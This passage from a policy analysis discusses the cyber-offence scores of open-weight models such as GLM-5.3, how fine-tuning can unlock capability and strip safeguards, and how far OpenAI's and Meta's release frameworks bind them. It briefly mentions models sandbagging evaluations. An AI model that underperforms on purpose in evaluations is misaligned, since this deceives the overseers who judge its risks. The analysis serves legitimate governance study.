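The two-week delay may still have done some good, because it gave Z.AI's partners a head start on fixing security flaws. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 such flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. But the stage was a weak way to decide whether to release the model. Z.AI gave an approximate release date at the start but has not said publicly what result would have stopped the release, and its model card includes no findings from the assessment. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their models that are best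 at exploiting flaws, and have no planned end to these restrictions.

Tse and colleagues' rules would have applied differently to GLM-5.3 depending on the test. They ask for standardised testing of models that match the closed frontier, and for the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit only of models that exceed it. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, slightly ahead of the best closed models in Z.AI's comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4%, far behind those models' 77% to 78% but far ahead of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 seems the more relevant comparison because an attacker can download it, whereas using a closed model means getting past its safeguards.

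GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from additional training. Anyone with Z.AI's skill, data and computing power could in principle have started from the GLM-5.2 weights, which had been public since June, and reached a similar score. Tse and colleagues say that developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. By that standard, GLM-5.2 was already capable of about 54% on ExploitBench at release, though it scored 24%. A tampering evaluation with a modest budget would almost certainly have missed that capability.

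### How far developers' own rules bind them

The frameworks of OpenAI and Meta bear most directly on open weights, because both companies publish some models and keep others closed.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework comes close to requiring a tampering evaluation. It calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and for additional testing, such as fine-tuning, if the weights will be released. Releasing the weights of an existing closed model counts as a new deployment if it means the earlier reports no longer apply. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI says it will either find a method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound.

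Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is less specific. Meta usually tests a version without safety mitigations and designs its tests around the planned release, including ways someone might enhance the model's capabilities. Meta also promises to update its published risk report when a model goes from closed to open.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concluded that layered mitigations and deployment safeguards reduced Muse Spark's catastrophic risks to acceptable levels. In August 2026, Meta said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026). Downloaded weights don't include deployment safeguards, so Meta can't rely on those safeguards again and would need to show what the newer model can do without them.

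On paper, both companies' rules strictly limit release after a bad result. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Meta requires mitigations to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk. Since fine-tuning can remove nearly any safeguard built into the weights, a strict reading of either rule would prevent the company from publishing such a model's weights.

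However, the companies decide for themselves whether the rule applies. OpenAI compares its test scores with indicative thresholds set in advance, then judges holistically whether the model has reached High. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, its leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either of them can approve the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI never states in its sections on safeguards how sure it has to be, so the sections are a weak commitment.

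OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, disclose the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are reasonable for a closed service, but they would restrain OpenAI much less if the competitor had published its weights, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none.

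A case from 2026 shows how the wording leaves room for interpretation. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. While preparing the model it called Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability. To continue development safely, it used isolated test environments, strengthened protection for the weights and increased monitoring. This may not have broken the rule, since failing to rule out a level is not the same as finding that a model has reached it. But capability tests normally give uncertain results, so a developer that wants to be bound by them has to say beforehand whether it will treat "cannot rule out" as reaching the level.

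The law could make some of these promises more binding. California can penalise a developer that breaks its published framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices align with Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A regulator may find it harder to enforce a commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. Even in the Frontier Governance Framework, a regulator could more easily enforce "we will not publish the weights of a model that scores above 57 after fine-tuning" than a promise to minimise risk sufficiently.
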